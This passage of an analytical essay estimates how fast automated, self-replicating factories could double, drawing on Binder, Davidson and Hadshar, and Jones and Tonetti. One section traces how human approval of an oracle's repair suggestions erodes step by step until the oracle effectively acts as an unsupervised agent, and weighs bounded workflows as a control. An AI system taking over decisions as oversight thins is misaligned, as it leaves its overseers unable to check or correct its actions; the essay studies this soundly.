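| Fixed programs | Those the oracle foresaw | The machine stops, or robots replace it | Faults outside the programs |
| Programs plus relayed questions | Also new faults that people can describe and fix | A person asks the oracle and decides what to do | The number of people |
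| Autonomous AI on site | Potentially all of them, including those that need a redesign | The AI diagnoses the fault and directs the repair | The AI's ability and whether the holder can trust it |

Even fixed programs can respond to sensors, switch to a spare tool or try a part again, and an oracle could write responses to many thousands of faults in advance. But suppose, using invented numbers, that a factory has 10,000 machines and that each has a fault its programs can't handle once every 500 hours on average. If the faults occur at random and nobody fixes the machines, fewer than a quarter will still be running after 30 days. Within a year, almost certainly all of them will have stopped.

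The programs could instead tell robots to replace any machine that stops, which requires no understanding of the fault. Dercuano's *Self replication changes* expects recycling to replace many repairs in self-replicating systems, much as the body renews bone. It also notes that growth depends on how long a machine lasts as well as how quickly it can build another. In the invented factory, each machine would fail about 17 times a year. If the factory needs a year to make one full copy of itself, it can't replace every machine 17 times in that year. It could replace a gripper or a sensor that often, so this method works only if robots can find the faulty part and swap it using little of the factory's output.

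Industry already has a modest equivalent of relayed questions. BMW's Factory Genius answers maintenance workers' queries using equipment manuals, fault reports and shift logs, according to Automotive Manufacturing Solutions' *Shopfloor intelligence using AI*. Amazon's Vulcan, a robot arm that stows and picks warehouse items, calls in a person for the rare cases it can't handle. A customer of the robotics company Physical Intelligence has remote staff who step in when its robots need help, and reports that better models have made the job less tiring. Oracles would make each of these workers more effective, but a growing factory would need more workers.

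### How many people it takes to answer the questions

In the factory with 10,000 machines, each with one unprogrammed fault per 500 hours, people would receive 20 questions an hour. Suppose each question takes 15 minutes, including the time to describe the fault, read the oracle's answer and act on it. That makes five hours of work every hour, so at least five people must always be on duty. After ten doublings, there would be 1,024 such factories, which together would generate 20,480 questions an hour and need at least 5,120 people on duty.

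Staffing one post around the clock takes 4.2 employees on 40-hour weeks, so the holder would employ about 21,500 people. That is a very small staff for more than ten million machines, and less than two and a half times the peak workforce at Vogtle. A holder could probably recruit enough people for a thousand factories. But another ten doublings would take 22 million employees, so the human execution limit would eventually return.

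The staff would also grow much faster if 500 hours is optimistic. A robot with an 84-second cycle, as at BMW, completes about 21,400 cycles in that time, so to fail only once it would need a success rate of 99.995 percent. At 99 percent, it would misplace something every 2.3 hours. If every mistake needed a person, 10,000 of these robots would require more than a thousand people on duty from the start. But many mistakes would not need a person, because the robot could try again or put the part aside.

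Short trials can't show whether a machine is reliable enough. Xinhua reports that one robot in an electronics factory completed 2,283 tasks in eight hours without an error. By a standard statistical rule, that result is compatible, at 95 percent confidence, with an average of one error every 2.7 hours. Showing that the robot averages no more than one error every 500 hours would take 1,500 hours without an error, or about two months of continuous work.

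For five people to remain enough, faults per machine would have to halve every time the number of machines doubled. After ten doublings, each machine could need help only once in 512,000 hours, or about 58 years. It would help that the machines were alike, because once one person solved a new kind of jam, the holder could send the solution to every factory and nobody would have to solve it again. If each doubling of the machines raised the rate of new problems by only half, 288 people would be on duty after ten doublings, instead of the 5,120 needed if the rate doubled each time.

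But identical machines also share their defects. A type of seal that wears out after 9,000 hours would fail in thousands of machines within weeks of one another, perhaps including those that make new seals. The average number of questions would then be a poor guide to how many people the holder needed.

### When the holder has built an agent

A holder who was short of staff would be tempted to remove people from the exchange a little at a time. Consider a press that jams during the night:

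1. A technician photographs the jam, asks the oracle about it, considers the answer and clears the press.
2. The holder connects the factory's cameras to the oracle, so the technician no longer has to describe anything.
3. A robot carries out the oracle's suggestion after the technician approves it.
4. The technician now has a hundred suggestions an hour to approve and stops reading them closely.
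5. The robot goes ahead unless someone objects within ten seconds.

The holder never installs a new AI, but by the fifth step the oracle receives information from the factory, chooses a response and moves the machines, so it is effectively an agent. Strictly, it stopped being advice-only when people no longer decided what to do with its answers. Most of the protection that people provided was already gone at the fourth step, when the technician had 36 seconds for each suggestion.

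The holder could also reach the same point in one step by asking the oracle for software to run the factory. If the plant has many unforeseen faults, the most effective software might well be able to observe, plan and learn from its mistakes, which would make it an autonomous AI even if nobody had intended to create one. A holder would want such software because it could answer all 20,480 questions an hour without extra staff.

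### Bounded workflows and the faults they might miss

Eric Drexler, an engineer better known for proposing molecular manufacturing, treats intelligence as a resource that people can organise into workflows, in which separate systems perform limited tasks. He rejects the assumption that very capable AI must be a single agent. He argues that people may not need agents to get most of what advanced AI could offer, though he does not claim that agents are impossible. On this view, much of the safety could come from how people arrange the whole system, and less would depend on every component having good aims.

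One AI system might identify a jam from camera images, and another might propose ways to clear it. A third would test the proposals in a simulation, and ordinary software would reject any that broke a rule about force, temperature or access. A robot would then carry out the chosen repair, and the task would end. None of these systems would need a memory of earlier jams or a goal of growing the factory. Together, they could respond as quickly as an on-site agent, and people could inspect the records of each stage.

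The weakness of this plan is that somebody has to decide in advance what each system may look at and do. Suppose bearings begin to fail early in several factories. The cause might be a worn grinding wheel, a new batch of lubricant or a small error in the measuring instruments. Finding and fixing it could involve comparing records from different sites, stopping a line for an experiment and redesigning a part. A workflow that could only replace bearings would leave the cause in place, while one allowed to investigate and change anything would have much of the freedom of an agent, even if it consisted of many separate pieces.

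Drexler's approach offers a reasonable solution: give a diagnostic workflow wide access to information but no power to act, and require a new decision before anyone carries out its plan. This allows open-ended thinking without allowing open-ended action. It would be slower, and a person or another AI would still have to make the decision. For routine faults, which are probably the majority, these drawbacks seem well worth accepting.

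If bounded workflows handled 99 percent of the questions in the invented example, 51 people would be on duty after ten doublings instead of 5,120. The number would return to 5,120 after between six and seven more doublings. However, the remaining 1 percent of questions would include the hardest faults, which a person could rarely resolve in 15 minutes. If each remaining question took a person eight hours, the holder would need about 1,640 people on duty, roughly a third of the original number.

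## How fast factories could double with present methods

The time a factory without workers would take to build another one depends mainly on how much equipment it takes to make new equipment, which ordinary industrial statistics record. Researchers have used these statistics to estimate how quickly today's machines could multiply if they no longer needed people. Most of their estimates fall between nine months and two years per doubling, and none relies on new designs from an oracle.

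### An economy that makes one good

Suppose an economy makes a single good, which serves both as machinery and as the material for making more. Production uses up a fraction *a* of its output as inputs, each unit of yearly output requires *k* units of machinery, and a fraction *d* of the machinery wears out each year.

An economy with K units of machinery then makes K ÷ k units of output a year. After inputs, (1 − a)K ÷ k units remain. Replacing worn-out machines takes dK of these, and the rest becomes new machinery. Dividing that addition by K gives the growth rate:

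g = (1 − a)/k − d

The Von Neumann growth rate is the fastest steady rate an economy can sustain if it reinvests everything. For example, suppose that making 100 tons of output a year takes 70 tons of machinery (k = 0.7) and uses up 50 tons of inputs (a = 0.5), and that a tenth of the machinery wears out each year (d = 0.1). Replacements take 7 tons, which leaves 43 tons to add to the original 70, a growth rate of 43 ÷ 70, or 0.61 a year. New machines start making further machines at once, so growth compounds continuously and the doubling time is 0.693 (the natural logarithm of 2) divided by 0.61, or about 1.1 years.

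| Change to the example | Growth rate per year | Doubling time (years) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.61 | 1.1 |
| Machines run twice as many hours (k = 0.35) | 1.33 | 0.5 |
| Machines run half as many hours (k = 1.4) | 0.26 | 2.7 |
| Machines wear out twice as fast (d = 0.2) | 0.51 | 1.3 |
| Inputs take 60 percent of output (a = 0.6) | 0.47 | 1.5 |

Doubling time depends most on how many hours the factory runs. A factory that now works one shift could grow much faster by also running all night. But an unstaffed factory whose machines keep jamming might run for fewer hours than a staffed one, and would then copy itself slowly even if robots eventually cleared every jam.

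*Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (Trammell and Korinek, 2023), a review of the economics, uses nearly the same equation. Growth equals the share of output that people save times the number of machines one machine can build in a year, minus wear. In the example, one machine builds 0.71 machines a year. If people consumed half of that output, growth would fall to 0.26, the same as if the machines ran half as many hours.

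### Many industries growing together

A real production system makes thousands of goods and needs them in the right proportions. A simplified example has two industries, a machine works and a steelworks, whose machinery never wears out. To make 100 tons of machines a year, the machine works uses up 60 tons of steel and needs 50 tons of machinery. The steelworks uses up a fifth of its own steel, so it has to make 75 tons to supply those 60, which takes another 75 tons of machinery. Together they need 125 tons of machinery to make 100 tons a year, so they can grow at a rate of 0.8 a year.

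They can do this only if the machinery is divided correctly between the steelworks and the machine works. If the steelworks held 25 of the 125 tons, it could send only 20 tons of steel to the machine works, enough for 33 tons of new machines. The growth rate would start at 0.27, and most of the machine works would stand idle until the steelworks had grown enough to supply it.

The same calculation works for any number of industries. Let x be the list of their yearly outputs. Let A be a table of the inputs that each industry uses up per unit of output, D a table of the replacements it needs, and B a table of the equipment and buildings it must hold. Steady growth requires

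x = Ax + Dx + gBx

The equation requires each industry to make just enough to cover the inputs, replacements and new equipment that all the industries need from it. A theorem about tables of this kind guarantees that exactly one mix of industries satisfies the equation with every output above zero. The growth rate g for this mix is the fastest the whole system can sustain.

Damon Binder solved the equation for the United States in Part 1 of *The AI Industrial Explosion* (2026). Binder combined the American government's 2017 tables of what each of 398 sectors buys from the others with figures on each sector's equipment and buildings and how fast they wear out. Binder also added public roads, water systems and power utilities, which figures for private industry leave out. Assuming free labour and plants running their present hours, the growth rate was 0.61 a year, the same as in the one-good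 example.

Binder repeated the calculation for 18 industrial countries with coarser data. The average growth rate was 0.54 per year, excluding Ireland and the United Kingdom, whose figures looked unreliable. Germany had the lowest rate, 0.39, which gives a doubling time of 1.8 years, compared with about one year for France. The comparison does not include China, where a holder could probably build fastest.

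Binder describes the rate as a maximum for any economy that uses these production processes, including one built from scratch. It is therefore a fair estimate for a self-replicating production system with full closure. A system that bought its electricity and chips could double faster for a while, because it would not have to build its own power stations and chip plants.

### From free labour to a realistic rate

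All these figures assume that machines do every job in all 398 sectors, from repairing furnaces to keeping the accounts, and that industry otherwise makes things as it does now. Binder then adds the costs and delays that the free-labour calculation leaves out. Each row of the table includes everything in the rows above it.

| Included in the calculation | Present hours | Round-the-clock shifts | Every hour of the week |
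|---|---|---|---|
| Free labour | 0.61 | 0.85 | 1.38 |
| Robots and computers to replace workers | 0.56 | 0.79 | 1.26 |
| Doubled equipment needs in mining and fuel extraction | 0.51 | 0.70 | 1.20 |
| Delays in delivery and construction | 0.45 | 0.59 | 0.95 |
| Some output consumed | 0.23 | 0.32 | 0.57 |

The "round-the-clock shifts" case allows time for repairs, tool changes and cooling, and the "every hour of the week" case assumes no downtime. Binder expects an automated economy to fall between the two. With delays but no consumption, that gives a growth rate of 0.59 to 0.95 a year, or a doubling time between 1.2 years and 9 months. At present working hours, doubling would take about a year and a half. A new system that still stopped often for repairs might well begin near that rate.

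Cheap robots would barely slow growth. Binder assumes humanoids that cost $30,000 and each do the work of about four people, because they work almost nonstop. Data centres would control them and also replace office workers. If robots cost ten times as much and replacing workers took ten times as much computing, the growth rate at present hours would fall from 0.56 to 0.33 and the doubling time would rise from 1.2 years to 2.1. Binder later wrote that such an increase would not significantly affect the growth rate, which seems to understate the effect. The expensive case may be closer to current technology. At the speed of the best AI models in the earlier bin-picking test, a factory would need about seven robots for every one in Binder's main case.

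Construction delays slow doubling because machinery in a half-finished factory makes nothing. Binder assumes an average delay of one month for equipment and six months for buildings. Materials arrive gradually during construction, so an average delay of six months allows about a year to put up each building. A delay loses more output in a fast-growing economy, because the equipment and materials tied up in construction could otherwise have been used to build more factories.

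Permits could add years to these delays. As a rough test, suppose the average delay for buildings rose to two years, as it would if construction took about four years. In Binder's round-the-clock case, before any extra mining costs, the growth rate would fall from 0.79 to 0.49 and doubling would take 1.4 years instead of 0.9. Waiting for permits before buying materials would probably slow growth less, because a holder could apply for many sites in advance.

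A government's refusal to allow a site is different from a delay, because a site that never opens contributes nothing. According to the summary of Forethought's *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?*, a podcast interview with Binder, the economy would still double roughly every year under heavy regulation. That is plausible for rules that add cost or time, but not for rules that forbid the factories. Binder replies that some state or country would allow the factories, and profits would draw them there. This is a good argument that a worldwide ban would be hard to maintain, but it helps an individual holder less. If their home country refused, they would have to move a network of mines, power stations and factories abroad and rely on another government's consent.

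The last row allows for consumption. Binder uses a standard economic rule for weighing consumption now against more of it later, and gets doubling times of 1.2 to 2.2 years, so the economy can grow quickly even while people consume some of its output. A single holder might reinvest more than a whole society would, since the factories can build more factories without anyone consuming their output. But the holder would still have to sell something to pay for land, taxes and imported parts.

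### Running short of oil

Binder's headline range may be too fast for sustained growth, because cheap oil would run out. Building the equipment for an economy four times the present size would largely exhaust the world's oil reserves. Coal would last much longer, but burning it on that scale would be catastrophic for the climate. A growing economy would therefore have to switch most of its energy supply to electricity from other sources.

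Solar and nuclear plants take more equipment per unit of energy, which raises k. With round-the-clock shifts, robots and computers, but no construction delays, Binder found the following rates:

| Energy supply | Growth rate per year | Doubling time (years) |
|---|---|---|
| Fossil fuels at present costs | 0.79 | 0.9 |
| Oil and gas extraction needing five times as much equipment | 0.58 | 1.2 |
| Nuclear, at projected 2030 costs | 0.50 | 1.4 |
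| Solar with four hours of batteries, at projected 2030 costs | 0.45 | 1.5 |

The headline range is meant to account for a switch away from fossil fuels by doubling the equipment needed for mining and fuel extraction, which lowers the growth rate only from 0.79 to 0.70. Binder's electric cases lower it to 0.50 or less. If construction delays slowed those cases in the same proportion as the main one, the doubling time would be roughly 1.6 years for the nuclear case and 1.8 for the solar case. Binder also puts the doubling time of an electrified economy closer to two years than one.

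Even that may be too fast for solar power. The calculation assumes that factories run all night, but four hours of battery storage would not last that long. The factories would need more storage or another source of power after dark, or they would have to stop at sunset. Each of these would lengthen the doubling time, although cheaper panels and batteries would shorten it.

Metals are a smaller problem. Nearly all the copper ever mined is still in use, so doubling the amount of equipment in the economy would take about as much new copper as people have mined in all of history. Ore mined today contains roughly 0.5 percent copper, and Binder estimates that an economy ten times as large would have to use ore with about 0.15 percent. Below about 0.1 percent, the copper sits inside ordinary rock minerals, and extracting it could take 100 to 1,000 times as much energy. Industry could replace much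 of the copper with aluminium long before ores became that poor. Binder estimates that poorer ores would lower the growth rate by only about 0.02 over the first several doublings. A holder who wants a thousand factories would not come close to any of these limits.

### Whether chips would hold everything up

Chips are so hard to make that they might limit growth even if everything else could double every year. The small shares of data centres and electronics in Binder's figures don't rule this out. In the fastest-growing mix of industries, data centres account for 0.5 percent of output and electronics for 6.4 percent, but these shares measure cost, and a cheap component can stop production if nobody can make enough of it. The tables record what chip-makers needed for their output in 2017, not how quickly they could expand. The less detailed model in Part 2 groups chips with other electronics,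 so it could not reveal a shortage of chips alone.

The economy could still grow steadily even if some factories were slow to build. Suppose the average delay in a chip plant were a year and a half. At a growth rate of 0.6 a year, the economy would have to commit about 2.5 times as much equipment to chip-making as it would without the delay (e raised to the power 0.6 × 1.5). That is feasible for a small industry, and planners could start each plant early enough for the chips to be ready on time. At the beginning, however, nobody has started the extra plants, and spending more may not quickly produce more of the specialised machines they need.

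Recent growth in computing is encouraging. Trammell and Korinek cite an estimate that the total computing power of Nvidia's AI chips has doubled about every ten months for six years. Some of that growth came from better chips, so it should be left out of an estimate that assumes fixed technology. They calculate that the stock in early 2026 could support about 10 million virtual researchers if AI software were as efficient as the human brain. By the same measure, it could control about 10 million robots, more than enough for any plausible seed, although estimates of the brain's computing power vary by a factor of 10,000.

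Chip shortages therefore seem more likely to delay the first few doublings than to set a permanent limit. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* describes how robots might eventually remove the limit by mining the materials and building and running the chip plants. Until then, the factories would depend on chips made outside the system.

### Two simpler estimates

Davidson and Hadshar reached a similar answer by simpler methods, first by comparing the value of factories with the value of what they produce. In 2022, American manufacturers used $5.4 trillion of physical capital to add $2.6 trillion of value, so they needed about two years to add as much value as their capital was worth. Davidson and Hadshar thought that superhuman AI management could speed this up two to four times. After allowing for slow construction and the cost of labour, they estimated a doubling time of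 one year or less.

The one-good equation gives a doubling time of 1.8 years rather than two, because capital that produces 0.48 of its own value each year and loses a tenth to wear grows at a rate of 0.38 a year. A larger problem is that the estimate leaves out most of the supply chain, including the mines and power stations that supply the factories, which would also have to double. It also counts all manufacturing, including food and clothing factories, which can't make machine tools. Binder's tables deal with both problems. The assumed speed-up from AI is mostly a judgement, and without it the estimate would stay close to two years.

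Davidson and Hadshar base their other estimate on how long a humanoid robot would take to pay for itself. A manual worker in the United States earns about $40,000 a year. They assume that a robot could work three times as many hours and be twice as productive, which would make its work worth $240,000 a year. A robot that costs $100,000 would then pay for itself in five months. But the current price of a robot covers only a small part of the cost of the factory that made it, and doubling the number of robots every five months would mean building new factories in weeks. They therefore lengthen the estimate to between one and two years, then shorten it to about one year because AI would replace the engineers and managers whose pay is part of a robot's price.

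The time a robot takes to earn back its price is a weak guide to how fast robots could build more robots. The robot earns $240,000 only while manual labour is scarce enough to keep wages at their present level, and millions of robots would make it much less scarce. A robot can also earn back its price without making the motors and steel for another one. Davidson and Hadshar put less weight on this method, which seems right.

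The agreement with Binder is weaker support than it seems, because Davidson and Hadshar credit Binder and a colleague with suggesting the comparison of factory value and output, and all three estimates assume full automation and start from present prices. Davidson and Hadshar say real-world doubling times are likely to be "on the order of a few years" at first, even though both methods gave about one year. The world's stock of robots last took six years to double, while solar panels, smartphones and electric cars have each doubled about every two years at times of strong demand.

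### Why the first doubling of an economy takes longer

A country can't grow at its maximum rate until it has the right mix of industries. Construction makes up 4.7 percent of American output but would make up 19.5 percent in the fastest-growing mix. Machinery would have to rise from 1.1 to 17.1 percent, and basic metals from 0.6 to 6.7 percent. Like the two-industry economy with too small a steelworks, the United States has too few plants that make equipment for other plants, though it has plenty of shops, offices and hospitals.

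In Part 2 of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder modelled how quickly the country could correct this. The model divides the economy into 71 sectors and finds the fastest path to the best mix while keeping consumption at or above today's level. Binder measures progress by energy output, because everything else needs energy and power plants take so much equipment to build. The table shows how many years after full automation energy output would double and then double again.

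| Conditions | Energy output doubles | Energy output quadruples |
|---|---|---|
| Present hours, no delays | 4.3 | 6.2 |
| Round-the-clock shifts, no delays | 2.4 | 3.8 |
| Round-the-clock shifts, half-year delay, 50 percent saved | 4.3 | 6.6 |
| Round-the-clock shifts, one-year delay, 30 percent saved | 6.7 | more than 10 |

Binder considers four to five years the most plausible time for the first doubling. The second doubling is faster because by then the country has built up its machinery and metal industries, which double within months at the start. Saving more than about 70 percent of output doesn't speed up growth any further, because those industries can't expand faster however much money they receive.

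Salvaging existing buildings and machines would gain the country a few months at most, even if it could recover almost all the useful parts. People still need most of these buildings and machines, and a house contains little that is useful in a steelworks.

Making the robots would not be the slowest part of the expansion. With round-the-clock shifts, their number would pass 20 million in about the fourth year and reach the hundreds of millions by the eighth. The early figures are broadly in line with Epoch AI's estimate of how many robots human manufacturers could make by 2030.

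These timings assume a planner who can direct an entire country's investment. A government might come close to this in wartime, but a company would have to outbid everyone else for machinery and builders. For that reason, Binder expects the prices of physical goods to rise during the early boom.

A holder, however, does not need to double the economy. A small production system could start with the right mix of machines and buy what it lacks from a much larger economy. It could then grow at close to its maximum rate as soon as the seed worked, long before national energy output changed noticeably. Going from one unit to 1,024 (ten doublings) would take 12 years at 1.2 years per doubling, or 20 years at the two years per doubling that electrification might require.

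### How much a small start costs

A holder with limited money would start with less equipment, but the delay from this is surprisingly small. Binder illustrates it with an automated sector that reinvests everything and also receives a fixed share f of national output, Y, each year. If the sector has capital K, then K grows by gK + fY a year. Starting from nothing, after t years it reaches

K = (fY/g)(e^(gt) − 1)

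The automated sector matches the existing economy when K equals κY, where κ is the capital needed per unit of yearly output. Solving for t gives

t = (1/g) ln(1 + gκ/f)

The share invested appears only inside the logarithm, so investing less adds only a few more doublings, each of which takes the same time. If g is 0.6, cutting an already small investment to a tenth adds just under four years. Binder finds that investing 13 percent of American output each year, about the most the country could redirect, would double total output in about five years, while investing 0.1 percent would take about twelve. The United States produced about $29 trillion in 2024, so 0.1 percent is about $29 billion a year, a large but not impossible sum for a company.

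The growth rate, g, matters far more than the initial investment. Halving g would roughly double the wait, while halving the investment would add little more than a year. A holder should therefore be willing to spend a lot of time and money on a seed that copies itself faster.

This result assumes that even a small investment buys a sector that can reproduce. But the seed has a minimum size, which could be very large if the system needed nearly full closure from the start. A holder who can afford only a tenth of a working seed gets no self-replication until someone pays for the rest or the holder buys the missing parts from outside. The smaller investment therefore doesn't just delay the same growth by four years.

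### What happens if some tasks stay human

The most serious objection to these estimates is that full automation might be slow to arrive. Someone who shared Moorhouse's 2026 interview with Binder on the EA Forum commented that Binder's work shows an industrial explosion is possible but reveals very little about how likely it is. This is fair, because the calculations of how fast machines would multiply without workers assume full automation and provide no evidence that it can be achieved.

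Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, model what happens in the meantime. They treat production as a chain of tasks in which more of one can't easily make up for less of another. For example, unlimited steel does not produce more buildings if there is nobody to wire them. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, argues that this "weak links" view is the main reason economists expect much less growth from AI than people in the industry do.

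In Jones and Tonetti's model, making some tasks infinitely productive, while output from the others stays the same, multiplies total output by

(1/(1 − s))^(σ/(1 − σ))

Here s is the share of costs that went to the improved tasks, and σ, the elasticity of substitution, measures how easily one task can replace another. Jones and Tonetti use a σ of 0.3. With that value, if AI did all intellectual work infinitely well, and that work made up a third of the economy, total output would rise by less than 20 percent.

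An oracle without robots is in much the same position, so this illustrates the human execution limit. Davidson and Hadshar's tenfold gain from advice is far larger because they assume that manual work would improve too, whereas Jones and Tonetti hold it fixed. The actual gain could lie anywhere between the two, depending on how much better people work when an AI guides them.

If machines can do all but 5 percent of tasks, the same formula gives a 3.6-fold increase in output. Binder argues that production could grow 20-fold before it needed more workers. The figures differ mainly because Binder lets people freed from other jobs move to the remaining 5 percent of tasks, while the formula keeps output from those tasks unchanged. Binder's assumption makes more sense over several years, although not everyone can learn jobs such as electrical work. Binder also expects AI to automate the last tasks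 by the time production has grown 20-fold, which may be right, but production tables can't confirm it.

It also matters which tasks remain. Jones and Tonetti list several that people may still do for decades: comforting a patient with dementia, teaching a kindergarten class, playing professional sport, negotiating a delicate deal and rewiring a renovated building. The first three would limit growth in an economy where people want care and entertainment, but they would not stop factories from building factories. Rewiring certainly could stop them, and negotiation might. A self-replicating production system has the advantage of needing a narrower range of work than a whole economy, but it still needs every task in that range.

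Jones and Tonetti also simulate future growth under different rates of machine improvement. If automation continues as it has across American business, growth reaches only 2.5 percent a year by 2075. If all machines improve as quickly as those in the computer industry have, growth approaches 10 percent by 2040, and the model produces infinite income around 2060 unless some essential tasks always need people. Infinite income is impossible, but the model produces it because nothing in it limits growth once machines do everything. Jones and Tonetti therefore agree with Binder that full automation would transform growth, and differ mainly over how soon it might come. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Jones (2026) also argues that growth will speed up only after machines take over the vast majority of weak links.

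The dates in both simulations deserve less weight than the mechanism. Jones and Tonetti estimated past automation by asking ChatGPT which tasks machines had performed in which years, an approach they call "heroic". They found that machines across American business had improved at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than workers. When they halved the estimated rate of automation, that minimum fell to 0.1 points. Both simulations also base their pace on decades before AI could do much of this work. In *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026), Bayesian Investor expects automation to come earlier and predicts growth of at least 30 percent by 2040.

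### Automating research and automating production

Trammell and Korinek distinguish automating production from automating research. If machines can do all the work of production, they can build more machines, and growth rises sharply even if technology never improves again. If machines can do only research, the effect on growth is less certain, because people still have to make things and new ideas become harder to find.

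Based on one estimate of how productive research has been across the economy, automating research alone would raise the long-run growth rate of technology from a third of the population growth rate to half of it. If population grew by 1 percent a year, technology would improve by 0.5 percent a year instead of 0.33. Growth could temporarily surge much higher while computers took over research. Research has also been far more productive in some fields, and if chip design were typical, automated research could produce explosive growth by itself.

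An oracle can automate much of research but none of production, so on these figures its advice might bring a burst of new technology without lasting rapid growth. A self-replicating factory would change that by automating production too. The two kinds of automation also help each other, since an oracle would use research to work out how to automate the remaining tasks.

In the September 2025 revision of their review, Trammell and Korinek looked for early signs that production was becoming self-reinforcing in this way and found little evidence of it in the supply chains for robots and computer equipment.

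## How far doubling times could shrink

The estimate of roughly one year per doubling assumes that machines do every job but industry otherwise keeps the methods it used in 2017. Companies designed those methods around human workers at human wages, and Binder considers them a poor fit for a robot economy. An oracle could redesign them, which might shorten the doubling time to several months. Doubling in weeks would require new kinds of equipment, and the most detailed public estimate for such equipment covers only the energy supply.

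### Factories designed without human workers

In Part 3 of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder asked how fast the American economy could double if it changed its methods but used only technology that exists or has existed. One change is to stop paying for things that only people need. A mining company, for example, rents offices, runs payroll software, buys lunches and uses vehicles with cabs for their drivers. Binder went through everything the 398 sectors buy or own and removed what served human workers. Vehicles and industrial buildings would still be needed but could be simpler, so Binder took 10 percent off their cost. Offices and other commercial buildings accounted for the largest savings.

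Equipment could also be cheaper and wear out sooner. A machine that lasts 30 years makes sense when the economy grows slowly. If the economy doubled every year, it would be about a billion times larger after 30 years, so the machine's later work would hardly matter. In the earlier one-good example, 100 tons of yearly output took 70 tons of machinery. A 50-ton design would raise growth from 0.61 to 0.80 a year, even if it wore out twice as fast.

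Binder also accounts for better management and methods that use more labour. The best plants get about 50 percent more output than average from the same inputs, and Binder assumes that AI could close roughly a third of that gap. Robots and computers would do a worker's job for about 8 percent of the present wage, so factories could use more of them in place of some specialised machinery.

### Borrowing methods from 1947

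The government tables behind these estimates go back to 1947. If labour had been free, the economy of 1947 could have reproduced itself more than twice as fast as that of 2017. Between those years, companies replaced workers with machines, which raised output per worker but also increased the machinery needed to produce each ton of steel. An old mill with fifty workers and little equipment is a bad investment at present wages, but it would be a good one if cheap robots did the workers' jobs.

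Binder found 97 goods that were similar enough to compare across the decades, and used a program to select the best production method for each from those used in 1947, 1963, 1972, 1987 or 2017. Each method uses suppliers from the same year, so a 1972 aluminium smelter also uses 1972 construction methods and 1972 law firms. The table gives the results for factories that run around the clock.

| Changes to present methods | Growth rate per year | Doubling time (months) |
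|---|---|---|
| None | 0.63 | 13 |
| Nothing built or bought for human workers | 0.88 | 9.5 |
| The same, with better management, shorter-lived equipment and more labour | 1.28–1.41 | 5.9–6.5 |
| Nothing for human workers, with older methods for goods measured in physical units | 1.12 | 7.4 |
| All comparable older methods, with better management and shorter-lived equipment | 1.69–1.84 | 4.5–4.9 |

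Binder's central estimate is a growth rate between 1 and 2 a year, or a doubling time of four to eight months. The savings on offices and human services are the most reliable part of this estimate. The figures for shorter-lived equipment are much less reliable, because the AI model Claude supplied the limits on how far each type could shrink, and Binder says these limits aren't based on measurements.

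Every row except the first also assumes that permits take no time and that builders match the fastest construction on record. If an economy would grow at rate r without delays, and new equipment takes L years to start work, its actual growth rate g satisfies

ge^(gL) = r

With a half-year delay, growth is 0.70 a year when r is 1 and 1.71 when r is 4, so making the machinery four times as productive speeds growth by a factor of only 2.4. A holder who still had to wait for permits would gain much less from better factories than Binder's table suggests.

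### Why energy sets a ceiling

Part 3 does not recalculate doubling times for when cheap fuel runs out. *The AI industrial explosion part 4* compares two versions of an economy with robots, round-the-clock shifts and nothing built for human workers. With today's fuels and no delays, it could double in about seven months. If it ran on electricity from today's solar plants, it would take 17 months. This slower doubling would erase most of the gain from redesigning the factories, unless the solar panels were redesigned too.

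The reason is that solar panels take a lot of energy to make. A power system's energy payback time is how long it takes to produce the energy used to build it. A panel that took 100 megajoules to build and produces 10 a day has a payback time of ten days.

A power system that supplies the energy for its own growth can grow no faster than one divided by its energy payback time. Suppose the payback time is T days and the panels now produce P megajoules a day. Each additional megajoule a day of capacity takes T megajoules to build. If all the energy goes into new panels, capacity rises by P ÷ T each day, which is a growth rate of 1/T. Using energy for anything else slows growth. With a payback time of ten days, the maximum growth rate is 10 percent a day, and the shortest doubling time is 0.693 × 10, or about seven days. Doubling takes less time than payback because each new panel immediately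 supplies energy to build more.

A system can exceed this ceiling for a while by taking energy from outside, as the solar industry did. pv magazine's *New research suggests PV industry is a net electricity producer* (2013) describes work by Michael Dale and Sally Benson at Stanford University. About five years earlier, the industry had used 75 percent more energy to make and install panels than its panels produced, and it probably became a net producer only in 2012. No Tech Magazine's *Energy cannibalism* (2012) explains the term for a fast-growing energy industry consuming the output of existing power plants. A holder could do the same by buying electricity from the national grid, until the system needed more than the grid could spare.

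### A solar power system built to last one year

Ordinary solar panels at large plants take about a year to generate as much energy as was used to make them, mainly because manufacturers build them to survive for decades outdoors. Binder designed a system that would last one year instead. Its panel is a plastic film that weighs about 100 grams per square metre and resembles the sheeting farmers lay over soil. Machines would unroll it on the ground and staple it down. The film contains two layers of perovskite, a family of crystals that absorb light so strongly that each layer can be half a thousandth of a millimetre thick.

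Copper cables would gather the current, and aluminium lines would carry it to the factories. At night, power would come from iron-air batteries, which charge by turning iron ore into metal and discharge as the metal rusts.

With batteries and 1,000 kilometres of transmission lines, each watt of steady supply takes 0.90 megajoules to build. A watt delivers 0.0864 megajoules a day, so the payback time is 0.90 ÷ 0.0864, or 10.4 days. The cables, converters and lines account for almost two-thirds of the energy, and the panels for about a sixth. The payback time therefore falls to 4.3 days if the factories stand beside the panels, and rises to 28.4 days if they are 3,000 kilometres away.

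Replacing the whole system every year sounds wasteful, but at this payback time it would use only about 3 percent of the energy produced. (It would also leave a great deal of old plastic.)

Producing the materials with less energy could shorten the payback time further, but chemistry sets a minimum energy for extracting a metal from its ore. The best iron and aluminium plants already use only about twice that minimum, and they have barely come closer to it in decades. If every material in the 1,000-kilometre design took only the minimum energy to produce, the payback time would be 3.4 days.

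### Counting the factories that build the panels

The figure of 10.4 days includes the energy to make the panels, batteries and lines, but not the energy to build the factories that make them. This omission is harmless in a slow-growing economy, where the energy used to build a factory is spread over decades of output, but it matters in a fast-growing one, because most factories are new and have made very little.

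If a machine takes M megajoules to build and makes n panels a day, then after t days its construction has added M ÷ (nt) megajoules to each panel. In an economy growing at a rate of g per day, the average machine is 1/g days old, so its construction adds gM ÷ n megajoules to each panel. At 5 percent a day, that age is only 20 days.

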